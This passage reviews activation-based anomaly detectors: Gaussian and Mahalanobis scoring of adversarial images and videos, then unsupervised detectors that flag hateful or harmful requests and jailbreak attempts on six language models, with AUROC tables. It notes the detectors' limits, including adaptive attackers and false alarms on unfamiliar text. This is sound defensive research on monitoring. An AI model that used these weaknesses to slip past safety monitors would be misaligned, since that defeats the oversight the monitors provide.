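They attacked images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The table shows AUROC in percent for detecting the altered images. The shared matrix represents the approach of Lee and colleagues, and the last column fits several Gaussians to each class.

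| Network and layer | Shared matrix | Matrix per class | Mixture per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, output layer | 84.4 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Digits, two layers further in | 62.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| ResNet for CIFAR-10, last block | 87.9 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| DenseNet for CIFAR-10, last block | 83.6 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| DenseNet for CIFAR-10, third-last block | 80.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The flexible models did better in every row, by the largest margin inside the digit network. However, the attack on the CIFAR-10 networks was strong, changing each pixel by 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This adds a fine pattern to the whole image, which should shift the statistics of many channels. A subtler attack may shift them much less.

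Ahuja and colleagues also tested an attack that adds a four-pixel-wide border to every frame of a video. The network recognised human activities with 84.1% accuracy on ordinary videos, but only 4.2% on attacked videos when the attacker knew its structure and weights. Softmax confidence was higher on the attacked videos, so its AUROC was only 12.0%. At the output layer, a shared covariance matrix gave an AUROC of 83.2%, and separate matrices gave 99.4%. When the attacker didn't know the network, accuracy fell only to 63.1%, and separate matrices detected the attack with an AUROC of 90.8%.

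In 2023 Walkowiak and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, including one that changes a single pixel. They point out that attacks often target the averaged features the classifier relies on, so a detector that uses the same averages works from features the attacker has manipulated. Combining several ways of pooling the feature maps significantly improved detection in their tests. Unlike the five-step method, their combined detector learns from examples of anomalies.

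Detecting ordinary attacks doesn't show that a detector can resist an attacker who knows how it works.

### Unsafe inputs to language models

The same kind of scoring can be applied to a language model's activations. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), Chen, Kur and colleagues fitted detectors to about 206,000 harmless examples for each of six models. They then tested the detectors on hateful language, requests for harmful content, and attacks designed to make the models ignore their safety training.

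Their detectors read one layer in the middle or later part of the model, at the last token of its reply, so an alarm comes only after the model finishes answering. Two baselines were a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and a full covariance matrix, and a mixture of 10 to 100 diagonal Gaussians. Like the five-step method, both learn only from normal data, but they use one layer and one token and do no pooling. The table shows AUROC and the share of unsafe inputs detected at a 5% false-alarm rate, both in percent.

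| Model | Full covariance, AUROC | Diagonal mixture, AUROC | Full covariance, detected | Diagonal mixture, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 75.6 | 78.0 | 26.4 | 34.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 89.2 | 88.1 | 45.8 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 91.3 | 90.6 | 40.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 94.2 | 45.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 84.3 | 92.5 | 42.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 90.1 | 86.1 | 64.1 | 62.4 |

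Each baseline had a higher AUROC than the mixture on three of the six models, but the mixture caught more unsafe inputs on four. These results don't establish that a single diagonal Gaussian would work, because a mixture can represent correlated features by placing its components along the direction in which those features vary together. Chen and colleagues chose settings such as the number of components by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

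Chen and colleagues' new detectors had average AUROCs of 90.4% and 90.9% on the five larger models, compared with 90.3% for the diagonal mixture and 89.3% for full covariance. A linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples had an AUROC between 97.2% and 99.3%. The simple Gaussian models were close to the best methods that learned only from harmless text, but well behind the classifier, which had seen the kinds of harm in the test.

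Harmless text from an unfamiliar source caused false alarms, as a new scanner did. Chen and colleagues tested one of their detectors on sentence-completion questions and on ordinary conversations with an assistant. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar harmless text, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new text, depending on the model.

They corrected this by grouping the activations into clusters and rescaling the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new harmless ones. False alarms on the new text fell to at most 4.1%. With the same correction, the diagonal mixture flagged at most 6.8% of that text. The labelled examples came from the same two collections as the test data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction would work on a third collection.
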